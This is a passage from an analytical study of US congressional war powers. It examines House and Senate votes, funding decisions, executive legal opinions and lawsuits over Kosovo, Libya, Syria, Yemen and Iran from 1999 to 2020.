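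The limit on ground troops would have constrained Clinton little, because he promised the Speaker in a letter the same day that he would seek Congress's support before sending ground forces in against opposition. It never became law. On 6 May Representative Ernest Istook tried to attach a similar ban to the emergency war funding bill, which Clinton needed and would sign, but the House voted the ban down. The Senate had passed its concurrent resolution in March, but in May it set aside John McCain's joint resolution, which could have given Clinton legal authorization. McCain's measure had reached the floor only because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it qualified for the fast track.

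In both chambers, support fell as a measure came closer to taking effect, which the abdication explanation predicts. But the paired measures were not identical. McCain's wording would have covered a ground invasion, so a senator could sincerely support the bombing and still reject his measure. Young had assured the House that nothing in the money bill authorized ground troops, which gave members a reason to think Istook's ban unnecessary.

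### The members who voted against both courses

Party explains much of the tied vote on the air strikes. Wilson (1999) counted 31 Republicans for the strikes and 26 Democrats against them in the Reuters report *House Fails To Authorize*. The House had split similarly on 11 March, before the bombing, when it voted 219 to 191 to authorize a peacekeeping force for Kosovo if the two sides reached an agreement. ProPublica's *House Vote 49* lists 44 Republicans for that force and 173 against. Party explains less of the vote on withdrawal, which Republicans favored by only 127 to 92 and Democrats opposed by 197 to 12, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 101*.

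At least 69 members, including at least 12 Democrats, voted against both authorizing the war and withdrawing from it. These minimums follow from the vote totals. Of the 213 members who voted against authorization, at most 139 can have voted for withdrawal, and at most five can have missed that vote.

The same method shows that at least 90 of the 213 members who had refused to authorize the war voted to fund it eight days later, on 6 May, and that at least 48 voted for the final bill on 18 May. The true numbers may be much higher, but finding them would require comparing the roll calls name by name. The totals alone do not show that any single member voted against authorization, against withdrawal and for the funding.

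The House as a whole looks more evasive than most of its members were. If nobody voted for both withdrawal and authorization, then 352 of the 434 members supported one or the other. The rest, fewer than a fifth of the House, were enough to defeat both by joining the war's supporters in rejecting withdrawal and its opponents in rejecting authorization. The House cast a similar pair of votes on Libya in 2011.

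Members who voted against both courses could have had reasons other than avoiding blame. Representative Joe Knollenberg told the House that he had "strong reservations" about the decisions that had led to the war, but he thought it important for NATO to continue. David Dreier, the Republican chairman of the House Rules Committee, thought Clinton was acting within his authority, and members who agreed could regard authorization as unnecessary. Some Republicans may have been unwilling to endorse a strategy they thought Clinton was handling badly, but feared that a sudden withdrawal would damage the alliance. Every combination of these votes can be explained without blame avoidance, so the roll calls alone cannot prove that any member was avoiding blame.

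At least 69 members voted against both authorizing the war and Campbell's resolution to withdraw. Saying that they expected the sixty-day limit to end the war by itself is a weak defense. The limit expired on 25 May, and Campbell's resolution would have required withdrawal at about the same time if both chambers had passed it promptly. A member who wanted the bombing to stop at the deadline therefore had little reason to reject the resolution, while anyone who wanted it to continue past the deadline needed Congress to authorize it.

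### How the money became consent

In April Clinton asked Congress for about $6 billion, mostly to pay for the air war until the end of September. The House Appropriations Committee more than doubled the total to $12.9 billion, adding money for spare parts, recruiting and training. House and Senate negotiators then moved the military money into a bill that also paid for hurricane relief in Central America. A member who disliked the war could have voted for the package to get the other spending, so the 90 or more switches are weaker evidence of blame avoidance.

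Clinton signed the bill on 21 May, four days before the deadline. It included more than $5 billion for the Kosovo war and related operations but did not mention the War Powers Resolution. Under section 8(a) of the resolution, funding a war does not authorize it unless the funding law says so. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless advised the attorney general that month that Congress had authorized Clinton to continue the war by funding it. The office explained its reasoning in the written opinion of December 2000, after the Supreme Court had declined to hear a lawsuit about the war.

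The lawyers began from the principle that Congress can approve a war without formally declaring it, including by passing a law that funds it. The Congress of 1973 could not take that option away from later Congresses, because no Congress can bind its successors. The lawyers therefore read section 8(a) as a guide to interpretation. If a funding law is ambiguous and does not mention the War Powers Resolution, the omission counts against reading the law as consent, but if Congress clearly intended the law to authorize the fighting, it does.

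The lawyers then argued that Congress's intention in 1999 was clear. Congress had provided money for a particular war at the president's request, in a special bill outside the routine budget. Cohen had told members that the money would pay for bombing through September, and the law required a report on planned deployments over the same months. Several opponents had also warned that the bill would authorize the war. Senator Peter Fitzgerald said he would not vote for money that others might treat as permission, as past presidents had done. The lawyers called the message of the April votes "ambiguous" and treated the funding as the only clear decision Congress had made about continuing the war.

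The argument has a serious weakness, because Section 8(a) lets Congress authorize a war in a funding law as long as the law includes a sentence stating that it does so. Congress had included such a sentence when it authorized the Lebanon deployment in 1983 and the Gulf War in 1991. The sentence is easy to write if the votes are there, but the House had just failed to find a majority for authorizing the air strikes, even in a form that would not have become law. Opponents' warnings are also less persuasive than they look, because people who want to defeat a bill often exaggerate its effects.

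Many supporters of the funding said they were voting to support the troops. Speaker Dennis Hastert told the House that it had shown misgivings about Clinton's policies the week before, but that Congress now stood with its soldiers. In the Senate, John Warner said that agreement on how Clinton was conducting the operations was "not now the question". Judge Raymond Randolph, one of the three appeals judges in the later lawsuit, wrote that Congress might fund a war only because it doesn't want to endanger soldiers in the field, and quoted an earlier ruling that "every schoolboy knows" this.

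The government's lawyers had a good reply to Randolph. The United States had no ground troops in combat in Kosovo, and its aircrews were in danger only while flying missions. Congress could have protected them by phasing out the money, as it had done in Somalia, or by limiting what Clinton could spend it on, but it did neither. So the fear of abandoning soldiers under fire was a weaker reason than usual for funding this war.

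The evidence on funding supports both the evasion and abdication explanations. Members who relied on section 8(a) were entitled to think that their silence did not amount to consent. Clinton's lawyers reversed that rule, which is what the evasion explanation describes. But the same members were paying for months of bombing that their own statute would make unlawful within days. They could have added a sentence authorizing the war or stating that the funding did not authorize it. Fitzgerald had warned at least the Senate how a president might use the omission.

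### Campbell's lawsuit

Corn's commentary in the *Military Law Review*, *Campbell v. Clinton*, recounts that Campbell and sixteen colleagues sued Clinton on 30 April. By the appeal there were 31 plaintiffs. They asked the courts to declare that he was fighting unconstitutionally and had to stop when the sixty days ended. Judge Paul Friedman dismissed the case on 8 June because the members had no standing, and the appeals court agreed in February 2000. Corn points out that the government's arguments for dismissal all depended on there being no "impasse" between Clinton and Congress, and that the government cited the emergency money as proof of Congress's support.

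Judge Laurence Silberman, writing for the appeals court, held that the members had "ample legislative power to have stopped prosecution of the 'war.'" Congress could have banned the bombing by law or cut off the money, but it had approved the funds, and the House had rejected even a concurrent resolution for withdrawal. The mixed votes counted against the members who sued, because they had lost in the House and were asking a court to reverse the result. This reasoning fits a dispute in which Congress has to act to stop the president, but it is less convincing under section 5(b), which is supposed to let Congress stop him by withholding approval.

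Randolph agreed that the case should fail but rejected Silberman's reasoning, which he compared to saying that you did not lose yesterday's battle because you can fight again tomorrow. He thought Clinton had not overridden the April votes, since Clinton never claimed that the House had approved the war. The members' real complaint, in his view, was that Clinton had ignored the War Powers Resolution. Tatel agreed that these members could not sue but thought a court could decide whether the war was legal if a plaintiff with standing brought the case. Silberman, in a separate opinion, thought no one could bring such a case, because judges had no workable standard for deciding what counts as "hostilities" or "war".

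No judge ruled on whether the money had authorized the war. Friedman wrote in a footnote that it had not, but the remark had no legal force because he had already found that the members could not sue. Under John Hart Ely's proposed statute, a ruling that the money had not authorized the war would have forced members who wanted the bombing to continue to find a majority for it in a House that had just split evenly on it.

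## Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2013, when one president avoided a vote and then asked for one

Barack Obama took the United States into an air war over Libya in March 2011 without asking Congress. In August 2013 he asked Congress to authorize a strike on Syria before ordering one. The two decisions are worth comparing because both times Democrats held the Senate, Republicans held the House under Speaker John Boehner, and Obama claimed that he could act alone. For Congress, the main difference was whether he asked its members to vote.

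### How the Libya operation passed the deadline

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi's government, and in March the UN Security Council permitted member states to use force to protect civilians. American forces began bombing on 19 March. Obama reported to Congress two days later, so the sixty-day period ended on 20 May. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that he could start the operation without congressional approval, because it expected the fighting to be limited in nature, scope and duration.

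NATO took command in early April. The United States moved into a supporting role, mostly refueling other countries' aircraft and gathering intelligence, but it also continued to carry out strikes. Morrison (2011), in *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel, and the Process of Executive Branch Legal Interpretation*, quotes a newspaper count from late June showing that American warplanes had struck Libyan air defenses about 60 times and drones had fired missiles about 30 times since the handover.

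On 20 May, the day of the deadline, Obama wrote to Congress instead of withdrawing or certifying that he needed the extra thirty days. Describing the letter to the House, Tom Rooney, a Florida Republican, said Obama "would welcome authorization but he's not asking for it". According to the Congressional Record, Rooney had asked administration witnesses before the Armed Services Committee whether they had come to request authorization, and they had said no. On 15 June, 26 days after the deadline, the administration first published its reason for thinking the deadline had no effect.

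### The argument that there were no hostilities

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended that reason before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. In 1988 he had explained why presidents almost always win such disputes.

He started from the statute's lack of a definition. In 1975 lawyers at the State and Defense Departments had told Congress that they took "hostilities" to mean American units actively exchanging fire with opposing units. Koh then argued that four limits, taken together, kept the Libya operation below that level after the April handover:

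- The *mission* was limited, because American forces were supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians under a UN resolution.
- The *exposure* of American forces was limited. They had suffered no casualties, had no troops fighting on the ground and were not trading fire with Libyan units.
- The *risk of escalation* was limited, since nothing suggested that the fighting would draw in American ground forces or spread to other countries.
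- The *means* were limited. Most American flights were for refueling and surveillance, and American strikes were far fewer than in Kosovo.

If all four limits held, the United States was no longer in hostilities when the sixty days ran out, so section 5(b) did not require Obama to stop. Koh did not claim that any one limit would have been enough.

The exposure limit is the most troubling of the four, because it measures the danger to Americans but not the violence they inflict. A country that can bomb from beyond its enemy's reach would seldom be in hostilities under this test, however many people it killed. The drafters in 1973 meant "hostilities" far more broadly. Koh's summary also understated the danger. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee and a supporter of the operation, told the House that the military would not send up refueling planes without other forces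 to suppress enemy fire, because Libya might shoot the planes down. Koh could have answered that the danger was low because the strikes had worked, but then the absence of hostilities would depend on continued bombing.

In written answers to Senator Richard Lugar, *Questions for the Record*, Koh (2011) also distinguished the statute's "hostilities" from the same word in the international law of war, which he said had not generally governed the statute. An American pilot could therefore be fighting in an armed conflict under the Geneva Conventions without being in hostilities under the War Powers Resolution. Koh also accepted, as Lawfare reported, a 1980 Office of Legal Counsel opinion that Congress may constitutionally set a sixty-day limit. So the administration granted that the law was valid and argued that the facts fell outside it.

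That is a clear case of evasion. Louis Fisher, testifying on the same day as Koh, challenged the "hostilities" claim and three others the administration had made: that the UN Security Council could supply authorization, that NATO could add to it, and that the operation was not a "war" (Fisher 2011, *Libya and War Powers*).

### The lawyers who disagreed

Obama's lawyers disagreed about Koh's argument. Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's general counsel, both thought the operation amounted to hostilities. Goldsmith (2011), in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh*, wrote that they advised that section 5(b) required Obama to end the operation or scale it back. Attorney General Eric Holder supported Krass.

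Normally that would have settled the matter inside the government. The Office of Legal Counsel collects the views of the agencies concerned before it answers, and Morrison says presidents and attorneys general almost never overrule it. This time, according to an NBC News report he quotes, the White House told the agencies' lawyers to send their views to its own counsel, Bob Bauer, who passed them to Obama. Obama then chose Koh's view. Morrison warns that the report relied on leaks from officials with their own interests to protect, but he doubts further facts could fully justify what happened.

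The dispute complicates the usual account, in which executive lawyers loosen the limits a little with each opinion. The office that had approved the start of the operation would not approve its continuation, and Obama had to bypass it. Morrison thought the prospect of public criticism normally deters presidents from bypassing the office. Obama got plenty of criticism, but the operation continued until NATO ended it on 31 October, more than five months past the deadline, after rebels had captured and killed Gaddafi.

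### The House votes of June and July

Members of Congress knew when the bombing had started without hearing it from Koh or Krass, but on 1 June Boehner said that Obama was "technically" in compliance with the War Powers Resolution. Two days later the House began a series of votes on the operation.

| Date in 2011 | Measure | Legal effect if it had completed its passage | House vote |
|---|---|---|---|
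| 3 June | Declare that the president shall not put troops on the ground (House resolution) | None | Passed 268–145 |
| 3 June | Withdraw from Libya within fifteen days (concurrent resolution) | Disputed since *Chadha* | Failed 148–265 |
| 24 June | Authorize the operation for one year, without ground forces (joint resolution) | Binding | Failed 123–295 |
| 24 June | Bar money for the operation, with four exceptions (bill) | Binding | Failed 180–238 |
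| 7 July | Bar money for Libyan rebel groups (amendment to a spending bill) | Binding | Passed 225–201 |

The first of these was Boehner's own resolution, which forbade something Obama had already promised not to do. It also stated that Congress had not authorized the operation and could withhold funding for it. Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, introduced the withdrawal resolution under section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution. The Congressional Record and Voteview's *112th Congress > House > Vote 410* (2011) show that Boehner's milder text won 120 more votes than Kucinich's on the same day.

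On 24 June the House voted on two measures that could have become law. *House rejects measure to continue US role in Libya* (Cassata, 2011) reported that Obama had said he would welcome the first, the one-year authorization. It failed by 172 votes, with only 8 Republicans in favor and 70 Democrats against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 493*. SBS noted that the House had not refused to authorize a military action since Kosovo. Hours later the House rejected the second measure, Rooney's bill to restrict funding. The House Democratic Whip's *House Floor Wrap-Up for June 24, 2011* (2011) gives both tallies, and Voteview's *112th Congress > House > Vote 491* (2011) confirms the tally on Rooney's bill.

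Of the 238 members who voted against Rooney's proposal to restrict funding for the operation, at most 137 can have voted to authorize it or missed the authorization vote. At least 101 members therefore voted against both measures, and at least 74 of them were Republicans. JURIST's *House votes down authorization for Libya mission but continues to provide funding* (2011) called the two results contradictory, and members seem to have refused to take responsibility for either course.

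The text of Rooney's bill makes that reading less certain. It exempted search and rescue, intelligence and surveillance, aerial refueling, and operational planning, which made up most of what American forces were still doing, so some opponents of the war saw the bill as permission to continue it. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, warned the House not to "enter a war through the back door", and 89 Republicans voted against the bill. Smith opposed it for the opposite reason. He thought it would end the whole mission, because the permitted flights could not go ahead without the forbidden strikes.

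Other members had reasons that fit neither camp. Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, said she preferred the authorization because it would expire after a year, whereas Rooney's bill set no end date for the support it allowed. Marcy Kaptur of Ohio supported both measures. She thought Congress should have taken up the question in March, but that doing so late was better than not doing it at all.

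Kucinich offered a way to tell these motives apart. He urged colleagues to vote for Rooney's bill as a first step and then, two weeks later, for a complete ban on funding the war, which he was sponsoring with Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican. Members who had rejected Rooney's bill as too weak could support the ban, but the House rejected it too. Outside the Beltway's *House Blocks Funds For Libya Rebels, Refuses To Defund War* reports that the House barred money for the rebels on the same day, which left the American bombing untouched. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who proposed barring that money, said he wanted to stop the erosion of Congress's authority over war.

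The July votes are the best evidence for abdication in the Libya case, though they don't prove it. Gaddafi was losing ground by then, and a member could think Obama had broken the law and still not want to save Gaddafi by pulling out. The funding bans were also unlikely to take effect even if they passed the House, because the Senate had a Democratic majority and Obama could veto them. So a member who wanted to look tough on Obama could have voted for a ban at little risk, but most did not.

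A request for new money would have been a stronger test, but Obama never sent Congress a separate request for Libya. The Pentagon used money it already had. Kaptur wrote to Obama on 22 March to ask which accounts the money for the operation was coming from, and three months later she told the House that she had received no answer.

Partisanship explains part of Congress's response. Morrison found it hard not to conclude that opportunism drove much of the congressional opposition, since Boehner accepted the administration's position on 1 June and began attacking it weeks later. Almost all House Republicans then refused to authorize a Democratic president's war. But party loyalty does not explain why 89 of them voted against restricting the war's funding, or why 70 Democrats refused Obama the authorization he had said he would welcome. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a one-year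 authorization on 28 June, but the full Senate, which Obama's party controlled, never voted on it.

Kucinich and nine other members sued Obama in June, but a judge dismissed the case in October because they lacked standing. During the funding debate Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, quoted Obama's words as a senator: "No law can give Congress a backbone if it refuses to stand up". McCaul meant to embarrass Obama, but the remark also fairly summarizes John Hart Ely's view of Congress. Koh's definition of hostilities explains how Obama continued the operation past 20 May, but not why the House, which had refused to authorize it by a margin of 172 votes, went on to reject each attempt to cut off its funding.

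### The request on Syria

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack on suburbs of Damascus killed more than a thousand people, hundreds of them children, by the American government's count. Obama blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and prepared a missile strike. Britain was expected to join, but on 29 August the House of Commons voted against taking part, 285 to 272. Meanwhile, more than a hundred members of the US House had signed a letter urging Obama to get authorization from Congress before striking.

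On 31 August 2013, Obama announced that he would ask Congress to approve a military strike on Syria. He sent both chambers draft legislation the same day (Obama, *Letter from the President*, 2013). The White House's *President Obama Speaks on Syria* (2013) described a targeted action that would not be open-ended and would put no American troops on the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama calls for congressional approval for military strike on Syria* (2013) reported that he still believed he could act without Congress but wanted its members to share responsibility for the decision. He also said that the military's readiness to strike was "not time sensitive". Congressional leaders agreed to take up the question when the summer recess ended on 9 September.

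This removed the obstacle central to the evasion explanation. Nobody could dispute whether the sixty days had begun, because there was no fighting yet. The president had put a specific proposal in writing and told Congress when he wanted an answer. When reporters asked whether he would let Congress rewrite the draft, he said he was open to changes that kept the purpose of the mission and that he was confident of winning the vote, according to a White House transcript.

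The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved an authorization of force by 10–7 on 4 September, before the recess was over. DW's *Senate panel passes Syria vote* (2013) reports that it limited the use of force to at most 90 days and barred American troops on the ground in Syria. The vote does not seem to have been partisan, although Government Executive's *The First Low Hurdle for Military Action in Syria Is Cleared* (2013) called it that. Wakeman's *SFRC Approves Syria Authorization Language* (2013) reports that three Republicans, Bob Corker, John McCain and Jeff Flake, voted yes. Government Affairs Institute's *Foreign Relations Committee Sets Up Full Senate Showdown* adds that two Democrats, Tom Udall and Chris Murphy, voted no and that a third, Edward Markey, voted "present".

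Markey's vote was a clear case of declining to choose, although he had been a senator for less than two months. The committee as a whole did better than the abdication explanation predicts. It worked quickly, and it wrote a time limit and a ban on ground troops into the text instead of giving Obama unrestricted authority. But its members knew that their vote might not decide whether he struck Syria. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee backs Obama on Syria strike* (2013) noted that only hours earlier Obama had left open the possibility of striking even if Congress refused.

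The request was in trouble in the House almost at once. Boehner and the Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, both supported a strike, but few of their members followed. By 6 September, The Washington Post counted more than half of the House as opposed or leaning against a strike, and about two dozen members in favor. Too many senators were still undecided to predict the result in the Senate. The count relied on statements to reporters, and members who lean against an unpopular proposal can still change their minds when their leaders press them. Even so, Obama would have needed to win over nearly all the undecided House members and some of those leaning against a strike.

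On 9 September a reporter in London asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid a strike. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that he did not expect this to happen. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly urged Syria to accept, and Syria welcomed the idea. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, postponed the first procedural vote, planned for 11 September. In a televised address on 10 September, Obama asked congressional leaders to postpone the votes. The United States and Russia agreed on terms for removing the weapons on 14 September, and neither chamber voted on the strike.

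### Whether Congress restrained Obama

On one reading, Congress worked as a check on the president. Most of the House had made clear that it would refuse to authorize force, Obama saw that he was going to lose, and he took the first respectable way out. This anticipatory restraint would also count against the abdication explanation, because members who supposedly avoid decisions about war had asked for this one and were ready to vote no.

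This reading depends on what Obama would have done after a refusal. He had kept the option of striking anyway. But on 6 September his deputy national security adviser, Tony Blinken, told NPR that Obama had neither the desire nor the intention to act without Congress, and a president who asked for permission and lost badly would be unlikely to launch missiles the next day. So the threat of defeat probably influenced him. However, the Russian proposal offered to remove all of Assad's declared chemical weapons, which a limited strike could not do, so Obama might have accepted it even with a comfortable majority in Congress.

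The members' readiness to refuse also counts for somewhat less because no was the safe vote. Polls showed more Americans against a strike than for it, and many members reported that their constituents were overwhelmingly opposed. Few members objected when the vote did not take place, but Obama had asked for the postponement himself, so their silence does not show that they were relieved, although some surely were.

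Syria does fit Ely's view that legislators will take positions on war when somebody makes them. Obama asked Congress to vote without a judge's involvement, and within a week most House members had told a newspaper which way they leaned. Over Libya in 2011, he had left the question vague, and many members of a similar House had voted against every option.

But the two cases differ in more than whether the president asked for a vote. In Libya, American forces were already in action beside their allies, so a member who voted to stop them might have had to answer for whatever followed. In Syria, doing nothing meant no strike. The House refused to approve the Libyan war in 2011, but the war continued. It seemed ready to refuse again in 2013, and its reluctance might have prevented a strike on Syria. A general preference for leaving things as they are would produce both results, whatever members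 thought about blame.

Obama also chose which military action to bring to Congress. He asked about Syria after Britain had dropped out, when the strike could be delayed, and he may have wanted to share responsibility for the decision more than he wanted permission. He did not wait for Congress in Libya, where Gaddafi's army was closing in on Benghazi. The two cases therefore cannot show how members would respond to a request that had to be answered within days. Because there was no final vote on Syria, they also cannot show how many members would have voted the way they told reporters they would.

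In April 2017, after another chemical attack in Syria, Donald Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base without asking Congress, and neither chamber voted to approve or condemn the strike. If Congress did restrain Obama in 2013, it could do so because he had asked it for a vote.

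## Yemen and Iran from 2018 to 2020, when majorities met a veto

The House refused either to authorize or to stop the wars in Kosovo and Libya. In 2019, by contrast, both chambers passed a joint resolution against military operations in Yemen that President Donald Trump wanted to continue. In 2020 they passed another on Iran, where he wanted to keep military action as an option. Trump vetoed both, and the Senate failed to override him each time. These votes are hard to explain as abdication, because majorities in both chambers went on record against a president when they could have stayed silent.

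Saudi Arabia and its allies began bombing Yemen in March 2015 to drive back the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that had seized the capital. The United States refueled the coalition's aircraft, shared intelligence and sold it weapons, but its own forces did not attack the Houthis, apart from an exchange of fire in October 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the War in Yemen* (2022), the Trump administration argued that this support did not put American forces in hostilities. Barack Obama's lawyers had made a similar argument about Libya while American aircraft were still firing missiles there.

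### From a failed motion to a Senate majority

In February 2018 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a joint resolution to remove American forces from the war in Yemen, except those fighting al-Qaeda. The Senate's fast track for such resolutions let him force a vote on removing it from the Foreign Relations Committee. On 20 March the Senate voted 55 to 44 to set his motion aside, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 58* shows that ten Democrats joined the Republican majority. The committee's chairman, Bob Corker, had promised hearings and new legislation. Robert Menendez, its senior Democrat, cited that promise as one of his reasons for voting to set the motion aside.

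Corker's promise led to a condition in the annual defense policy bill, which Trump signed in August. To keep paying for refueling, the United States needed the secretary of state to certify that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were working to end the war, let in aid and reduce harm to civilians. Four days before the signing, a coalition air strike hit a bus in a market and reportedly killed 51 people, 40 of them children. On 12 September, Mike Pompeo nevertheless certified that both governments were meeting the condition. Congress had left the executive to decide whether they met it and to waive it if they did not, the kind of arrangement Louis Fisher had complained about for decades.

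In October Saudi officials killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who lived in the United States and wrote for The Washington Post. On 28 November the Senate voted 63 to 37 to take Sanders's resolution out of committee. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 250* lists every Democrat in favor, including the ten who had voted in March to set the resolution aside. Fourteen Republicans voted with them. The Senate passed the resolution by 56 to 41 on 13 December, but ProPublica's *Senate Vote 266* lists only seven Republicans in favor.

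The abdication explanation predicts that support will fall as a measure comes closer to taking effect, but House leaders had made sure that this one could not, and senators knew it. Some Republicans may have preferred to express their anger through a separate measure, which the Senate passed the same day, holding the Saudi crown prince responsible for Khashoggi's murder.

### How House leaders prevented a vote

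Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, tried to force a House vote on Yemen in 2017 with a concurrent resolution. House leaders negotiated a delay, and the House passed a nonbinding substitute by 366 to 30. When he tried again in late 2018, Republican leaders removed the fast track for Yemen resolutions by adding a provision to two measures setting the terms of debate on other business, including the farm bill. Republicans could therefore help block a vote on the war by voting to begin debate on the farm bill.

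This protected members from a choice they might not have wanted to make, as John Hart Ely would have expected. It also protected a Republican president, which looks like the stronger motive because the House changed course once Democrats controlled it. The new House passed a Yemen resolution by 248 to 177 on 13 February 2019, six weeks after it convened. ProPublica's *House Vote 83* shows 18 Republicans in favor and no Democrats against.

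### The Yemen resolution and the first veto

The Senate passed its own version on 13 March by 54 to 46, again with seven Republicans in favor. The House passed the Senate's text on 4 April by 247 to 175, with one member voting "present" (House Democratic Cloakroom, 2019).

The resolution defined hostilities to include refueling coalition aircraft, which would have settled that question for this war if it had become law. But the Pentagon had already ended the refueling in November 2018. The Senate had also accepted an amendment allowing the president to keep sharing intelligence with the coalition if he judged it to be in the national interest. JURIST's *Congress passes joint-resolution condemning support for Saudi war in Yemen* (2019) described the resolution as aimed at help with aerial targeting and with coordinating military and intelligence activities, but did not mention the maintenance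 and spare parts that kept Saudi warplanes flying. Senators were therefore voting on an important principle, but the operation that remained was rather small.

Even so, some supporters of the resolution wanted it to cover less. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, proposed an exception for helping coalition countries defend their cities against missiles and drones. The Senate set his amendment aside by only 52 to 48, so at least two senators who voted for the resolution had voted to keep the amendment under consideration.

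Opponents of the Yemen resolution had arguments beyond loyalty to Trump. In the debate in the Congressional Record's *Directing the Removal of United States Armed Forces from Hostilities* (2019), Inhofe said that if Washington withdrew support, it would lose its leverage over the Saudis and worsen the humanitarian situation. Dan Sullivan of Alaska objected that refueling planes over Saudi Arabia, away from the fighting, did not amount to hostilities. He also complained that the resolution's supporters hardly mentioned Iran.

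Trump vetoed the resolution on 16 April, saying that it would weaken his constitutional authority and damage relations with allies. On 2 May the Senate voted 53 to 45 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds majority required. Seven Republicans voted to override, and all 45 votes to sustain the veto came from Republicans, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 94*.

Before that vote, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, reminded colleagues that Congress had once overridden a popular president on foreign policy. In remarks printed in the Congressional Record, he praised Richard Lugar, a Republican who had died that week. As chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, Lugar led the successful effort in 1986 to override Ronald Reagan's veto of sanctions on South Africa. A two-thirds majority is therefore difficult but possible to reach, even when the president's own party holds the Senate.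 By 2019 far fewer Republican senators were willing to override a president of their own party.

### The strike on Qassem Soleimani

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike near Baghdad's airport killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the Iranian force responsible for military operations abroad. Trump had not asked Congress for authorization, and the report he sent to Congress the next day was entirely classified. On 8 January Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. More than a hundred troops suffered brain injuries but none died, and both governments then held back from further attacks.

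The House passed a concurrent resolution against further hostilities on 9 January, by 224 to 194. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, offered the Senate a joint resolution instead. It directed Trump to end hostilities against Iran unless Congress authorized them, but left him free to defend against an imminent attack. The Senate passed it by 55 to 45 on 13 February, with eight Republicans in favor, and the House by 227 to 186 on 11 March. Trump vetoed it on 6 May, calling it a Democratic attempt to win the November election by dividing Republicans. The next day the Senate voted 49 to 44 to override, again short of the required two-thirds.

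House support did not fall between the concurrent resolution in January and the potentially binding joint resolution in March. This fits the structural explanation better than abdication. However, both votes came after the exchange of fire had stopped, so members did not have to choose whether to continue or abandon a campaign.

### How far short the overrides fell

Absences lower the number of votes an override needs. The Congressional Research Service says that overriding the Yemen veto required 67 votes, which would have been right if all 100 senators had voted. Only 98 voted, so it required 66.

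The table also includes three resolutions against arms sales connected with the Yemen war. In May 2019 the administration declared an emergency to bypass congressional review of more than $8 billion in weapons and services for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Both chambers passed the resolutions to block parts of the package, and Trump vetoed all three in July.

| Measure | Senate passage | House passage | Senate override vote | Yes votes needed | Short by |
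|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End involvement in the Yemen war (2019) | 54–46 | 247–175 | 53–45 | 66 | 13 |
| Block guided-bomb parts and production for Saudi Arabia (2019) | 53–45 | 238–190 | 45–40 | 57 | 12 |
| Block guided-bomb kits for the Emirates (2019) | 51–45 | 238–190 | 45–39 | 56 | 11 |
| Block bomb-fuze production for Saudi Arabia (2019) | 53–45 | 237–190 | 46–41 | 58 | 12 |
| End hostilities against Iran (2020) | 55–45 | 227–186 | 49–44 | 62 | 13 |

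The Yemen and Iran overrides would have failed even if every absent senator had voted for them, with totals of 55 and 56, far below the 67 needed. Supporters of the Yemen resolution had seven Republican votes and needed 13 more. Even the 14 Republican votes of November 2018 would have left them short.

The House never voted on overriding these vetoes, because a vetoed measure goes back first to the chamber where it began, and both resolutions began in the Senate. If House members had voted as they did on passage, the Iran resolution would have fallen 49 votes short of an override and the Yemen resolution 35 votes short, the same margin by which the Southeast Asia funding ban failed there in 1973.

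The structural explanation fits these results well. Nearly all the votes to sustain the vetoes came from the president's party, and there were enough of them to prevent an override. But members could also foresee that outcome. On the day the House passed the Yemen resolution, Roll Call's *House clears measure to end US role in Yemen* (2019) reported that Trump had promised a veto and that two-thirds support was unlikely. A member could therefore vote to end American involvement without expecting to answer for what happened in Yemen afterwards. Kevin Kosar's foreword to Marcum, Fisher and colleagues' *Congress and Foreign Affairs*, which he edited, calls such efforts by Congress "increasingly symbolic". Members who hoped to win and members who were content to lose both voted yes, so the roll calls do not distinguish them.

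### What happened to the funding limits

Defense bills offer a better test, because a majority in one chamber can refuse to pass them. In 2019 the House tried to use both annual defense bills, one for spending and one for policy. In June it added the text of its Yemen resolution to the spending bill, which passed 226 to 203 as part of a package. In July it voted 240 to 185 to amend the policy bill to ban support for the coalition's operations against the Houthis. It also voted 236 to 182 to halt sales of air-to-ground bombs to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates for a year, and 251 to 170 to bar money for an unauthorized war with Iran.

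None of these limits survived negotiations with the Republican-controlled Senate. The final policy bill banned refueling coalition aircraft in the Yemen war for two years, but the Pentagon had stopped the refueling 13 months earlier. Trump signed the bill on 20 December and stated that he would apply the ban consistently with his authority as commander in chief. Two weeks later he ordered the strike on Soleimani. On 30 January the House voted again, 228 to 175, to bar money for unauthorized force against Iran, but the Senate did not take up the measure.

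Something similar happened the following year, when negotiators removed from the defense policy bill a House provision that would have cut off logistical support for coalition air strikes, including the maintenance and spare parts that the 2019 resolution had left alone. Trump vetoed the bill anyway, over matters unrelated to Yemen, and Congress overrode him, with the Senate voting 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021. The override needed 63 of the 94 votes cast in the Senate, so it would still have passed if 18 of its supporters had voted no.

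That margin does not prove that the Yemen limit would have survived. Republicans controlled the Senate, and Inhofe, who had led the opposition to the resolution in March 2019, chaired the Armed Services Committee. The bill might never have reached Trump with the limit included. Party control therefore explains much of what the negotiators did.

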